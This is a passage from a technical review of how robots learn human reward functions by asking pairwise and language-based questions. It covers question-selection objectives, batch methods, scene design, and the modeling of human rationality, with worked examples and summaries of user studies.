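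Before the questions began, participants ranked the task's features, which the researchers described in plain language, to encourage consistent answers. The ranking brings people closer to the robot's model, which uses a weighted sum of the features. Someone who has just decided that distance to other cars matters more than speed will look for those two things in each pair, and is more likely to weigh them as the model does. Information gain uses the response model to estimate how difficult a question is, so it probably benefits from the ranking more than volume removal does. A person teaching a robot at home might never have thought about the features, and could be confused by some questions predicted to be easy.

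The robot also picked its questions from the same kind of stored pool as in the simulations, which puts volume removal at a disadvantage. Participants didn't have the "About Equal" option that helps volume removal.

None of these points gives a good reason to expect the opposite result. The ease ratings favored the same method in two simulations and on a physical arm, with two groups of participants, and the theory had predicted this result. The size of the advantage is much less certain.

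### What a question tells the person

Even an easy question can mislead people about what the robot has learned. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021) point out in *Here's What I've Learned* that people draw conclusions about the robot from what it asks. If two trajectories differ in some feature, the person assumes that the robot is unsure about that feature. If the feature stays the same from question to question, the person may guess that the robot has already learned it.

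In one example, a robot arm puts away dishes. From earlier answers, the robot knows that the person wants the dishes stacked, but not how high above the table to carry them. The most informative question shows one trajectory that stays close to the table and stacks the dishes, and another that stays high throughout and therefore never stacks them. The person can answer easily but comes away thinking the robot still doesn't know that the dishes should be stacked.

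A small calculation shows why maximizing information gain leads to this question. The features are the final distance from the stack and the average height. The robot is sure that the person dislikes distance from the stack and considers them equally likely to like or dislike height, so the candidate weights are (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8). Every question includes the trajectory that stays low and stacks the dishes, which has features (0, 0).

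| The other trajectory | ψ (distance from stack, height) | Expected volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays high, doesn't stack | (1, 3) | 0.496 | 0.56 |
| Starts high, then comes down and stacks | (0, 1.5) | 0.500 | 0.22 |
| Slightly higher, stacks | (0, 0.3) | 0.500 | 0.01 |

The first question is easy because the heights differ so much, but the arm can only get that difference by not stacking the dishes. The question still scores well on information gain because the loss of balance is small. Volume removal gives its top score to the other two questions, which both keep the dishes stacked, but this is an accident of the example, since neither measure has a term for what the person concludes. The third question, with two similar trajectories that both stack the dishes, is close to what Habibian and colleagues call the most revealing one. So the robot can learn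 almost nothing from the answer to the question that best shows what it knows.

To choose better questions, the robot needs a compact description of its own knowledge that a person could plausibly infer. Habibian and colleagues use the behavior that the current posterior would lead to. For each weight vector w in the posterior, let ξ_w be the best trajectory under w. The description consists of the mean and standard deviation of its features:

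μ = E_w[φ(ξ_w)], σ = the standard deviation of φ(ξ_w) over w

In the dishes example, μ might be (0, 0.5) and σ (0, 0.3). The robot would stack the dishes every time, but the carrying height would vary with the weights it used. Weight vectors that lead to the same trajectory get the same description. The robot then models the person as someone who doesn't know μ and σ at first and updates a probability distribution over them with every question they see.

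Habibian and colleagues choose questions by weighing the information the robot gains against the information revealed to the person, and the designer sets the balance. In the example, this favors the middle question, in which one trajectory carries the dishes high at first and then lowers them onto the stack. They prove that the rule shifts toward revealing questions over repeated interactions, which makes sense because the robot has less left to learn.

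Researchers used simulations, an online survey and in-person studies to test a rule for choosing questions that both inform the robot and show people what it has learned. When robots chose questions only to gain information, people learned no more about what the robot had learned than they did from random questions. When robots chose questions only to reveal what they had learned, they learned no more about the person than they would have from random ones. Robots using the combined rule learned as quickly as those using existing methods and also kept people informed.

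These results complicate the idea that information gain is the user-friendly choice. It did well when Bıyık and colleagues measured whether people could answer the questions, but no better than random selection when Habibian and colleagues measured whether people understood the robot. The remedy requires a model of how people interpret questions, in addition to the softmax model of how they answer them. The participant working with the Fetch arm who couldn't infer what the questions were asking may have had similar trouble understanding the robot, although the questions in that study came from volume removal.

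### Typed corrections instead of comparisons

Choosing between two trajectories doesn't let a person explain the choice. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) let people watch a single trajectory and type a correction such as "move farther from the stove". Their robot arm had to take a spoon from a hook above a toy stove without hitting the pan.

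To teach the robot what such sentences mean, Hirota and colleagues collected 321 trajectories and 496 sentences and trained the system to place both in one space of learned features, so that the difference between two trajectories lines up with the sentence that describes it. When the person types a correction, the system adds the sentence's vector to the features of the trajectory they watched, and the sum represents an imaginary, improved trajectory. The robot treats the correction as if the person had chosen the imaginary trajectory over the real one, and updates the reward with the usual softmax rule.

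The robot learns more from a sentence by considering what the person could have typed instead. Someone who mentions the stove and not the speed presumably thinks the stove matters more right now, so the system also assumes that the improved trajectory is better than those that other sentences would have produced. The study's dataset described three features: the arm's speed, its distance from the pan and how well it picked up the spoon. If a person mentions only one feature and a direction, there are six possible messages. Such a message can carry up to 2.6 bits, while a pairwise comparison can carry up to one.

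Ten people trained the arm once with typed corrections and once with pairwise comparisons, giving feedback 20 times with each. Half started with corrections and half with comparisons. After every five rounds, they rated the trajectory the robot currently ranked best from 1 to 5. Over the whole session, the ratings were higher with corrections (p < 0.05). In the final survey, corrections scored 23.9 percent higher on average.

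Corrections also took 11.3 percent less time per question than comparisons, even though people had to type them. Hirota and colleagues attribute this to the time people spent on comparisons watching videos of two trajectories and thinking about pairs that were nearly equal. Nine of the ten participants were satisfied with the time efficiency of corrections, but only one was satisfied with that of comparisons. Eight were satisfied with the convenience of comparisons, and six with that of corrections.

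The robot drew the pairs at random, so the study doesn't show that language beats well-chosen comparisons. Random pairs include near-ties, which may partly explain people's complaints about slow deliberation. The ten participants had also just taken part in another experiment, in which they improved a trajectory step by step with typed corrections. Hirota and colleagues acknowledge that this may have introduced some bias. The practice would have helped corrections more than comparisons.

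In a third experiment, with ten new participants, Hirota and colleagues kept the typed corrections and varied how the robot chose the trajectory to show, either at random or by information gain calculated over possible corrections instead of pairwise answers. Survey scores were 8.31 percent higher on average with information gain. Ratings of the learned behavior were not significantly better, either over the whole session or after the 20th question.

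The researchers blame the small set of trajectories. The robot had only 32 to choose from and showed 20, so if it never repeated one, a random selection would on average share 12 or 13 of its 20 trajectories with any other selection. In their simulations, which had hundreds of trajectories and 50 questions, choosing by information gain did speed up learning.

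## Generating questions in time: synthesis, pools and batches

A selection rule can only choose among the questions the robot can produce, and producing them takes time. In the Fetch study, participants waited about 45 seconds for each question. The robot can build a question by optimization or pick one from a stored pool, and it can choose questions one at a time or several at once. Researchers have used both volume removal and information gain with all these approaches.

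### Building a question by optimization

In the query synthesis that Sadigh and colleagues introduced, the robot varies four parts of a question: the starting state x⁰ and the other agents' actions u_R, which both trajectories share, and two action sequences u₁ and u₂ for its own car or arm. The dynamics f turn each action sequence into a trajectory, one time step after another:

xᵗ⁺¹ = f(xᵗ, uᵗ, u_Rᵗ)

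To score a question, the robot simulates both trajectories, computes their features, subtracts one set from the other to get ψ and evaluates the objective on its posterior samples. By the chain rule, the slope of the score with respect to each action is the slope with respect to ψ times the action's effect on ψ. A quasi-Newton method uses these slopes to adjust all the variables at once, estimating the score's curvature from the slopes at successive points, and repeats until the score stops rising.

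The search grows with the length of the trajectories. Biyik and colleagues count 2 · T · dim(u) + dim(x⁰) variables for T time steps with dim(u) controls each. The Fetch arm task has seven controls and 19 time steps, so each question involves 266 action values. They shortened the other tasks to keep synthesis manageable, but synthesis still couldn't produce questions for Fetch in a reasonable time.

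The search can also get stuck. When ψ is short, the information gain is about 0.18 · ψᵀΣψ bits, where Σ is the posterior covariance matrix. Its slope shrinks to zero as the two trajectories become alike, so a search that starts from a similar pair makes little progress at first. Learning was poor on Lunar Lander and Tosser in 2018 with volume removal and again in 2024 with information gain, so the trouble on these tasks probably comes from the optimization and not from the objective.

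Synthesis can also produce odd scenes when it is free to vary everything. Bıyık and Sadigh fixed the other car's movements in their experiments to get more realistic trajectories, leaving synthesis three of the four parts to optimize.

### Picking a question from a pool

The alternative is to simulate a large pool of trajectory pairs in advance. Bıyık and Sadigh generated 500,000 pairs from random inputs, computed ψ once for each pair and reused the set in every experiment. To choose a question, the robot only has to score the stored ψ vectors, which takes time proportional to the pool's size.

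This search can't get stuck in a local optimum, because it scores every pair in the pool. It also works when the simulator has no usable gradients or the dynamics are random. But the robot can only ask questions from the pool, which becomes sparser as the number of features grows. With four features, 500,000 points are as dense as a grid with about 27 values per feature. With six features, the equivalent grid has about 9 values per feature, and with ten it has fewer than 4.

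Random inputs also rarely produce purposeful behavior. Biyik and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter for learning, because a person's choice between two bad trajectories still reveals their weights, as long as the pool covers the feature space well. This holds for simulated people, but real people may find aimless trajectories harder to judge.

Using a pool saves time mostly because one search can supply a batch of questions. In the 2024 timings, sampling the posterior, scoring the pool and choosing ten questions took about 30 seconds in total, or about 3 seconds per question. Synthesizing one question took 36 seconds on Driver, so a robot that searched the pool again for every question would hardly have been faster there.

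### Why the best single questions make a poor batch

A batch is a set of questions that the robot chooses before it receives the answer to any of them. A batch of the ten questions with the highest individual scores often contains ten versions of one question, because questions with similar ψ have similar scores.

For example, suppose the robot's user is equally likely to be any of four people. Two care only about speed, one liking it and the other disliking it. The other two care only about the gap to the other car, one liking a large gap and the other a small one. Their weights on speed and gap are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The robot has eight questions to choose from and wants a batch of two.

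| Question | ψ (speed, gap) | Information gain alone (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 | (2.8, 3.0) | 0.70 |
| Q2 | (3.0, 2.7) | 0.69 |
| Q3 | (2.7, 2.8) | 0.67 |
| Q4 | (2.8, −2.6) | 0.66 |
| Q5 | (2.2, 2.9) | 0.62 |
| Q6 | (2.3, −2.7) | 0.61 |
| Q7 | (2.3, −2.4) | 0.57 |
| Q8 | (1.8, −2.2) | 0.47 |

In Q1, Q2, Q3 and Q5, the faster trajectory leaves more room, while in the other four questions it leaves less. Q1 and Q2 have the highest scores, which add up to 1.40 bits. Asked together, they give only 0.87 bits, because the answer to Q2 mostly repeats the answer to Q1.

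There are too many possible batches for the robot to check them all for the highest joint information gain. Bıyık and colleagues first reduce the pool to the 200 questions with the highest individual scores, but that still leaves about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten. Like Bıyık and Sadigh, they therefore use shortcuts that favor questions with high scores and dissimilar ψ. Optimizing a whole batch continuously tends to produce nearly identical questions.

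### Four shortcuts

**Greedy selection** takes the questions with the highest scores, here Q1 and Q2, and ignores their similarity.

**Medoid selection** groups the questions by the distance between their ψ vectors, with one cluster for each place in the batch. It then takes the medoid of each cluster, the question with the smallest average distance to the others in that cluster. Here the medoids are Q3 and Q7. The method uses medoids because there might be no pair of trajectories whose ψ equals the cluster's average.

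**Boundary medoid selection** first drops every question inside the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would make around all the points. This removes only Q3 and Q7. The medoids of the remaining clusters are Q1 and Q6, which are farther apart. When the outline surrounds the origin, this rule also tends to select long ψ vectors, whose questions are usually easier to answer.

**Successive elimination** repeatedly finds the two closest questions and removes the one with the lower score. Q1 and Q3 are closest, at a distance of 0.22, so it removes Q3. It then compares Q6 with Q7, Q1 with Q2, Q4 with Q6, Q1 with Q5, and Q4 with Q8, removing Q7, Q2, Q6, Q5 and Q8 in turn. This leaves Q1 and Q4.

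| Method | Batch | Joint information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Q1, Q2 | 0.87 |
| Medoid | Q3, Q7 | 1.25 |
| Boundary medoid | Q1, Q6 | 1.31 |
| Successive elimination | Q1, Q4 | 1.36 |

Successive elimination finds the best of the 28 possible batches here, because it keeps the highest-scoring question in each neighborhood. But it also favors isolated questions, because they have no close neighbor that scores higher. For a batch of three, it would have stopped one step earlier and kept Q8, the least informative question. Reducing the pool to high-scoring questions first makes this problem less severe.

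### Determinantal point processes

A determinantal point process is a probability distribution over subsets of a collection that gives diverse subsets higher probability. *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (Bıyık, Anari and colleagues, 2019) applies it to batches of questions, and the 2024 article by Bıyık and colleagues makes it the main method.

The distribution depends on a square matrix L with one row and one column for each question. The probability of a batch A is proportional to the determinant of L_A, the part of L that belongs to the questions in A. For two questions i and j, the determinant is

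L_ii · L_jj − L_ij²

The entries on the diagonal measure how desirable each question is, and L_ij measures how similar the two are, so similarity lowers the probability. Biyik and colleagues define

S_ij = exp(−‖ψ_i − ψ_j‖² / 2σ²)

L_ij = q_i^(γ/α) · S_ij · q_j^(γ/α)

where q_i is the information gain of question i. The constant σ sets how far apart two questions must be to count as different, and a higher γ gives more importance to information gain relative to diversity. The exponent α is a further control on diversity, which matters only if the robot draws a random batch.

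With σ = 0.5 and γ = α = 1, the determinant is 0.10 for Q1 and Q2 and 0.22 for Q1 and Q4. The process is therefore more than twice as likely to produce Q1 and Q4, the more informative batch.

The robot looks for the mode, the batch with the highest probability, rather than drawing a batch at random. The mode is faster to approximate and combines high scores with diversity. Finding it exactly is NP-hard, so the robot starts with the highest-scoring question and keeps adding whichever question raises the determinant the most. In the example, it picks Q1, then Q4. If it needed a third question, it would add Q5, for a joint gain of 1.51 bits, whereas successive elimination would keep Q8, for a joint gain of 1.49 bits.

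The 2019 preprint by Bıyık and colleagues also gives an algorithm guaranteed to find a batch of k questions whose determinant is at least 1/eᵏ of the highest possible. For k = 10, the determinant could still be about 22,000 times smaller than the highest possible, so the guarantee is a poor guide to how well the algorithm works in practice. In tests on random points, the algorithm did at least as well as the greedy algorithm in 93 percent of cases for k = 3 and 97 percent for k = 20. Bıyık and colleagues still used the greedy algorithm in 2024, because it takes much less computation for large batches.

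The distance between ψ vectors is a flawed measure of similarity, because swapping the two trajectories of a question turns ψ into −ψ but doesn't change what can be learned from the answer. Suppose the pool also contains the mirror image of Q1, with ψ = (−2.8, −3.0). It is farther from Q1 than any other question, so the process treats the two as extremely diverse and would pick them together, with a determinant of 0.25, although their joint information gain is only 0.87 bits. A random pool contains both orders equally often. Adding a second term to S_ij, computed from ψ_i + ψ_j instead of ψ_i − ψ_j, would make the process treat mirror images as the same question.

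### The entropy in the 2018 paper

The 2018 paper scores single questions by volume removal. For a batch, Bıyık and Sadigh aim to maximize an entropy they write as H(I₁, …, I_b | w), where I₁ to I_b are the answers. Read literally, this is the uncertainty that would remain in the answers if the robot knew w. Information gain subtracts this term because it measures the human's own uncertainty. A robot that maximized it would look for the questions that are hardest for the human to answer. In the example, Q1 would score 0.30 bits, Q8 would score 0.53, and a pair of identical trajectories would score 1.

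The rest of the paper doesn't fit this reading. The answers are independent given w, so their joint entropy given w is the sum of their separate entropies. The best batch would then be the questions with the highest individual scores, even if they were similar. Yet Bıyık and Sadigh call independence an invalid assumption and designed three of their four methods to avoid redundancy. They also present the entropy as another way of looking at the volume removal objective.

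The text describes the robot's uncertainty about the answers, which is the entropy of its predictions after averaging them over its current distribution of w. Like volume removal, this entropy is highest for a single pairwise question when both answers are equally likely. The formula therefore seems to contain a notation error, but the corrected version still has the weakness of volume removal. The 2024 article uses the joint mutual information, which subtracts the human's uncertainty for each question.

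### A guarantee that counts one question per batch

Bıyık and Sadigh extend the guarantee for volume removal to batches of b questions. Greedy selection and successive elimination remove at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best adaptive strategy if the robot asks b · ln(1/ε) times as many questions. For ε = 0.05 and b = 10, about 300 questions are enough to remove at least 95 percent of the volume the best strategy removes with 10.

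The proof relies on the fact that both methods always include the question with the highest score. Greedy selection takes it first, and in successive elimination it wins every comparison. Each batch therefore removes at least as much volume as that question alone, and the theorem for single questions applies to the sequence of top questions. The proof assumes that the other b − 1 questions remove nothing, so its bound on the number of questions grows in proportion to b.

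This bound is very pessimistic. In the example, Q4 adds 0.66 bits to the 0.70 from Q1. The bound is also no better for successive elimination than for greedy selection, even though successive elimination is meant to make the other questions useful. Medoid selection doesn't have the guarantee, because it may leave out the top question, as it does in the example. The greedy approximation of a determinantal point process has it because it starts with the top question, and the 2019 preprint states the theorem for that method too. The 2024 article drops the theorem, whose proof wouldn't work for information gain because information gain isn't adaptive submodular.

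### Batches in simulation

In 2018, Bıyık and Sadigh tested batches of 10 questions, chosen from the 200 highest-scoring pairs in the pool, on the linear system and five other simulated tasks. They ran the linear system ten times, with errors in the simulated answers. There, asking one synthesized question at a time gave the best alignment for a given number of questions, because each question could use every earlier answer. Among the batch methods, greedy selection did worst, then medoid, then boundary medoid, and successive elimination did best. All three alternatives were significantly better than greedy selection, and successive elimination was significantly better than medoid selection (p < 0.05 for each). The evidence for the remaining differences was weaker (p < 0.13).

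These tests compare 90 measurements per method, taken at nine question counts in each of ten runs. Measurements from the same run aren't independent, so the p-values overstate the certainty. In 2024, Biyik and colleagues instead simulated 100 users per task and summarized each run by the area under its alignment curve. The simulated users never made mistakes, although the robot assumed they might. Each answered 60 questions, or 90 on Lunar Lander.

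The determinantal point process was significantly better than every other batch method on four of the five tasks (p < 0.005), and successive elimination did best on the fifth, Lunar Lander. Biyik and colleagues also used simulated annealing, a general search method, to maximize the joint information gain directly, giving it no more time than the slowest other method. It beat greedy and medoid selection on all tasks, but successive elimination beat it on every task except Driver.

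The four shortcuts ranked in the same order in 2018, with volume removal scores, and in 2024, with information gain scores. The determinantal point process had also beaten them in 2019 with volume removal scores, except on the linear system, where it tied with successive elimination. The benefit of diversity therefore doesn't seem to depend on the objective. When Bıyık and colleagues tuned γ in 2019, the best value for Driver was 0, which ignores the scores and selects only for diversity among the preselected questions.

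Batches were much faster in both papers. The table gives the average number of seconds per question.

| Task | One at a time, 2018 | Batches, 2018 | One at a time, 2024 | Batches, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 79.2 | 5.3–5.7 | 36.4 | about 3 |
| Lunar Lander | 177.4 | 4.1–4.2 | 69.4 | about 3 |
| Swimmer | 188.9 | 3.8–4.1 | 146.3 | about 3 |
| Tosser | 149.3 | 3.8–4.3 | 46.2 | about 3 |

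The robot synthesized the single questions but picked the batches from a pool, so the comparison changes two things at once. Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge that this could bias the times, but argue that picking single questions from a pool would still be slow, because the robot would have to sample the posterior and search the pool again after every answer.

Biyik and colleagues also plotted learning against time for the first four minutes, and the determinantal point process was clearly ahead of both synthesis and random questions. In four minutes of computing, a robot can synthesize six questions on Driver, or choose about 80 in batches. The gap is smaller with real people, who need time to watch and answer. If an answer takes 15 seconds, each question on Driver takes about 51 seconds in total with synthesis and 18 with batches, so the advantage falls from twelvefold to threefold. Batches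 also let several people with shared preferences answer at the same time.

The robot learns the most from the first questions, but it must choose a whole batch before it can use any of that batch's answers. Both papers suggest starting with small batches and enlarging them later.

### Ten people, 150 questions each

Bıyık and Sadigh tested batches with ten people who had never used the simulators. Each person answered 150 questions on Driver and 150 on Tosser, in batches of ten that the robot chose by successive elimination. The 2024 article includes the same study, but the study doesn't test that article's objective because the robot scored the questions by volume removal.

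On Driver, most people's weights were very similar, as in the 2017 study, but two people differed. One preferred colliding with the other car to leaving the road, and the other regarded some collisions as near misses that were acceptable for speed. The robot was also less certain about these two people's weights. After about 70 questions, it drove safely and sensibly in the test scenario, where the researchers fixed its speed and it chose only the steering.

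On Tosser, participants could choose which of two baskets to aim for, and their weights fell into four groups. Three people preferred the closer basket. Most of the others preferred the distant one, but some of them ranked the closer basket second, while others ranked a long throw that missed second because it was at least an attempt at the distant basket. In the fourth group, the robot remained unsure because people didn't know how to compare throws that landed between the baskets. Learning took about 100 questions.

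The study shows that the robot can learn different preferences from batches. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show that batches worked better than single questions or that people minded the waiting less.

### Synthesis without a slow search

Work from 2026 reduces the computation needed for synthesis by using the problem's structure to find good questions, instead of following the gradient of the score through a simulator. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) does this for controllers that plan a short way ahead at every step. The system picks a starting state to explore beyond the existing data, then runs the latest learned controller and a randomly chosen earlier one from that state, and a person compares the two runs. This needs no search over trajectories, but as the learned controller improves, people should nearly always prefer it, so their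 answers become predictable and provide less information.

Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, return to the setting that Canal and colleagues studied, in which w is a person's ideal point and each question compares two items p and q. Their method, Info-Synth, uses a response model in which people answer unreliably both when the items are nearly identical and when they are very far apart. If d_p and d_q are the squared distances from w to the two items, the probability of choosing p is

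1 / (1 + exp(−f)), where f = (d_q − d_p) / (σ₀ √(d_p² + d_q²))

and σ₀ sets the noise. The difference in distance counts only in proportion to the distances themselves. With σ₀ = 0.1, a person chooses the closer item more than 99.9 percent of the time if the squared distances are 1 and 4, but only 55 percent of the time if they are 101 and 104.

If the posterior is a bell curve with mean μ and covariance Σ, the best question compares two items on opposite sides of μ, at equal distances from it, which makes both answers equally likely. The line between them follows the direction in which Σ has the largest variance. The robot then only needs to find their distance from μ, using a one-dimensional search that starts at the square root of the total variance. With variances of 4 and 1 along two axes, the search would start with the items 2.24 units to either side of μ on the first axis. As the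 robot becomes more certain, the items move closer together.

On four-dimensional synthetic data, Info-Synth estimated the ideal point better than random questions and an earlier synthesis method, except at very low noise, where the earlier method did about as well. When only a fixed set of items is available, Nadagouda and colleagues use the ideal question to filter the possible pairs, then compute information gain only for those that remain. On people's choices between text summaries, this was about as accurate as scoring every pair and took much less time.

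They also tuned the controller of a simulated wheeled robot, whose three gains set how strongly it corrects errors in its forward position, sideways position and heading. Each question compared two sets of gains. A program answered in place of a person, usually choosing the run that stayed closer to the desired path and answering more randomly when the runs were similar. Info-Synth had the lowest tracking error in every experiment, though choosing from a pool sometimes matched it. Because the answers were simulated, the experiment doesn't test whether people become less reliable when two options are very different.

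Gains suit this method because the robot can run any combination of them, whereas its dynamics rule out many pairs of trajectories.

### Designing the scene as well

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) builds questions from trajectories that are each optimal for some plausible reward, extending an approach that Tung and colleagues first tested in 2025. The robot samples many weight vectors from its posterior and keeps a set that point in different directions. A planner finds the best trajectory for each one, and the robot asks about the pair with the highest information gain. Ten weight vectors give 45 pairs instead of 500,000. The non-active method of 2017 also planned for sampled weights, but it drew only two and didn't score the resulting pair.

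Planning for different weights doesn't help if they all lead to the same trajectory, which often happens in a fixed scene. A delivery robot can't learn whether someone minds crossing grass if every route is paved. CRED therefore also chooses the scene. An outer search proposes settings such as the terrain of each street, the positions of objects on a table or the strength of the wind, and the planner generates trajectories for each proposal. Because the information gain has no usable slope with respect to these settings, the outer search uses Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the scenes tried so far and next tries one whose predicted information gain is high or uncertain. Sadigh and colleagues had already let the robot vary the starting state and the other car's actions, and CRED extends this to the surroundings.

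Tung and colleagues tested CRED with ten simulated users on Lunar Lander, on a tabletop task in which a robot carries coffee past other objects, and on a delivery task on street maps. They measured accuracy as the correlation between true and learned rewards over a grid of possible features. CRED reached 0.998, 0.979 and 0.906 on the three tasks. When the trajectories shown came from the current best estimate of the weights, accuracy leveled off at around 0.6. Removing either CRED's planning for different weights or its choice of scene lowered accuracy or slowed learning on every task.

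In one study, 25 people each answered six questions per task with each of three methods. To compare the learned rewards with known true ones, the researchers told participants what to prefer, for example that the coffee shouldn't pass over electronics. One of the two comparison methods used random trajectories in random scenes, and the other used the current best estimate. The table gives medians.

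| Measure | CRED | Random trajectories and scenes | Current best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, tabletop | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy, delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing (1–7, higher is easier) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

Every difference in favor of CRED was significant except its lead in accuracy over random trajectories on the tabletop task. In the delivery simulations, rewards learned from random trajectories in random scenes had been as accurate as CRED's, partly because the trajectories didn't have to reach the goal and so covered more of the feature space. But people found these trajectories harder to interpret, and the rewards learned from real people's answers were less accurate. This is evidence against the assumption that a pool only needs to cover the feature space.

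All three methods in this study used either information gain or no selection score, so the study doesn't test volume removal. CRED also brings back the heavy computation for each question. With ten weight vectors and 20 candidate scenes, the robot has to solve 200 planning problems before it can ask one. Tung and colleagues name this computation as a limitation and suggest evaluating the scenes in parallel.

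## When the assumed human answers or the reward features are wrong

Information gain avoids hard questions by predicting which ones people can answer. These predictions were right in the 2019 simulations because the simulated users followed the same softmax rule that the robot assumed. Real people may answer more or less consistently than this rule predicts, and they may care about things that the robot's features don't describe.

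### The rationality coefficient

Researchers call the coefficient β in the softmax the rationality coefficient:

P(I | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β I w·ψ))

A larger β means more consistent answers, and at β = 0 the human answers at random. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that leaving β out of the formula is the same as assuming β = 1.

A wrong β can change which question the robot asks. Suppose the candidate weights for speed and gap are (±0.8, ±0.6), and a passenger is equally likely to like or dislike speed and has an 80 percent chance of wanting more room. In heavy traffic, the robot can show two trajectories whose speeds differ by 0.5, or two whose gaps differ by 3.

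| Question | Difference in reward | Information gain if β = 1 (bits) | Information gain if β = 10 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly faster or slower | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.87 |
| Much more or much less room | 1.8 | 0.27 | 0.72 |

A robot that assumes β = 10 asks about speed. If the passenger's true β is 1, the answer provides 0.03 bits, about a tenth of what the other question would have provided. The answer also makes the robot 98 percent sure whether the passenger likes speed, although a passenger with β = 1 picks the trajectory that fits their weights only 60 percent of the time.

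A robot that assumes β = 1 asks about the gap. If the true β is 10, it gets 0.72 bits instead of 0.87, so in this example underestimating β loses less information than overestimating it.

Volume removal would ask about speed in both cases, because that question is evenly balanced. Overestimating β gradually removes the advantage of information gain, because the two rules choose the same pairwise questions when people make no mistakes.

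When the assumed β is very low, every predicted answer is close to 50 percent, and the score is roughly proportional to the variance of w·ψ. The robot then looks for the most extreme differences it can show. People may answer these questions badly too, if they become unreliable when two options are very far apart, as the Info-Synth response model assumes.

### Why β is hard to estimate

β can't be estimated from ordinary answers, because β and w appear in the model only as a product. Someone with β = 2 answers exactly like someone with β = 4 and the same weights halved. According to the survey, estimating β requires a calibration reward that the robot already knows. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), the robot gives people a reward to aim for, collects their feedback and picks the β that makes this feedback most likely. The paper presents this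 more as a simple way to study the effect of a good estimate than as a practical procedure.

When w is confined to the unit ball, its length can compensate for an assumed β that is too high but not for one that is too low. If the robot assumes 10 and the true value is 1, a weight vector of length 0.1 in the right direction predicts the person's answer probabilities exactly, so the robot can recover after enough questions, although with four features, vectors that short fill only 0.01 percent of the ball. If it assumes 1 and the true value is 10, it would need a vector of length 10, which the ball excludes.

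Even the correct coefficient doesn't guarantee the best behavior. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gave a robot a wrong value for a related coefficient and averaged the results over 50 random rewards. A robot with the correct value didn't always have the lowest expected regret, the reward lost by acting on what it has learned.

No single β accounts for careless slips. Under the softmax with β = 1, if one candidate reward scores the first trajectory 5 higher and another scores the second 5 higher, one mistaken click shifts the odds between them by a factor of about 150. The survey describes a different model, which gives people a fixed chance of error on every question. If they answer at random 10 percent of the time, no single answer can shift the odds by more than a factor of 19. Slips do the most damage under the softmax when the rewards are far apart, because it treats errors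 there as least likely, and information gain favors such questions.

### Learning how a person answers

In an appendix to "Asking Easy Questions", Bıyık and colleagues give two ways to handle an unknown indifference threshold δ, and both also work for β. The robot can average over the possible values of β or, with less computation, learn β together with w. As with δ, learning β and w together also gives positive scores to questions that teach the robot nothing about w. For example, suppose the robot knows that a passenger likes speed but considers a β of 1 and a β of 10 equally likely. A pair whose rewards differ by 0.4 still scores 0.19 bits, because the answer helps the robot learn how consistent the passenger is.

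Bıyık and colleagues simulated this joint learning for δ, and the robot still learned faster than with forced choices. They suggest that learning β could make features easier to design, but they did not test it.

A person's consistency can also change from question to question. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lowers β for comparisons of language model outputs where cognitive biases probably distort people's judgment.

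### Telling people which feature to watch

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, give each feature its own β in each question. In the softmax, this replaces w·ψ with

Σ_l β_l w_l ψ_l

where l runs over the features. Setting β_l to 0 means that the person ignores feature l when answering. The robot doesn't estimate these values. It tells the person which features to focus on and assumes that they comply.

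Asking a person to consider only some features can make a hard question easier. A passenger with weights (0.6, 0.8) on speed and room is indifferent between two trajectories with ψ = (2, −1.5). If the robot asks them to consider only speed, the reward difference becomes 1.2 and they pick the faster trajectory 77 percent of the time. But the robot no longer learns how they trade speed against room. And if the passenger weighs both features anyway, they pick each trajectory half the time, and the robot misreads their answer as evidence about speed.

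The method starts from demonstrations. People teaching a robot to carry coffee might steer it carefully around a laptop but pay little attention to its distance from a person. The robot uses a test from the researchers' earlier work to find the features the demonstrations taught poorly, and asks a language model which features are irrelevant to the task. It then edits its distribution over the weights, keeping what it learned about the well-taught features, discarding what it learned about the poorly taught ones, and pulling the weights of irrelevant features toward zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about the poorly taught features, so a robot that chooses questions by information gain asks about them.

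Merker and colleagues simulated a robot arm carrying either a utensil past a stove or a cup of coffee past a laptop. They scored each method by the true reward of the 20 test trajectories that the learned reward ranked highest. Across 20 combinations of task and poorly taught features, the edited distribution beat ordinary information gain by 13.0 percent after five questions and by 11.3 percent after ten. The largest gap was 30.8 percent, after four questions. When the robot wrongly classified a well-taught feature as poorly taught, it threw away a useful estimate and so started out worse.

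In simulation, when one feature was poorly taught, explanations helped at first, but performance later declined. The answers kept increasing the weight of that feature, and because w must stay in the unit ball, the weights of the other features shrank. When the robot gave explanations without editing its distribution, it ended up performing worse than with ordinary information gain. Merker and colleagues suggest broadening the explanation to more features as the robot learns, but have not tested this.

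In a study of the coffee task, 12 people tried all four combinations of edited or unedited distribution, with and without explanations. For each combination, they answered ten questions on each of two tasks. Editing the distribution and adding explanations each improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each), and they worked better together than separately (p = 0.002). Participants found questions easier with explanations (p = 0.002), and their average workload fell from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. Editing the distribution didn't make the questions feel easier.

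Participants didn't significantly prefer any of the four versions. One participant wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features without help. The study's design also favored the method, since the researchers told participants what to prefer and gave the robot the correct list of poorly taught features. All four versions chose questions by information gain, so the study doesn't show whether volume removal would benefit as much.

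### When a feature is missing

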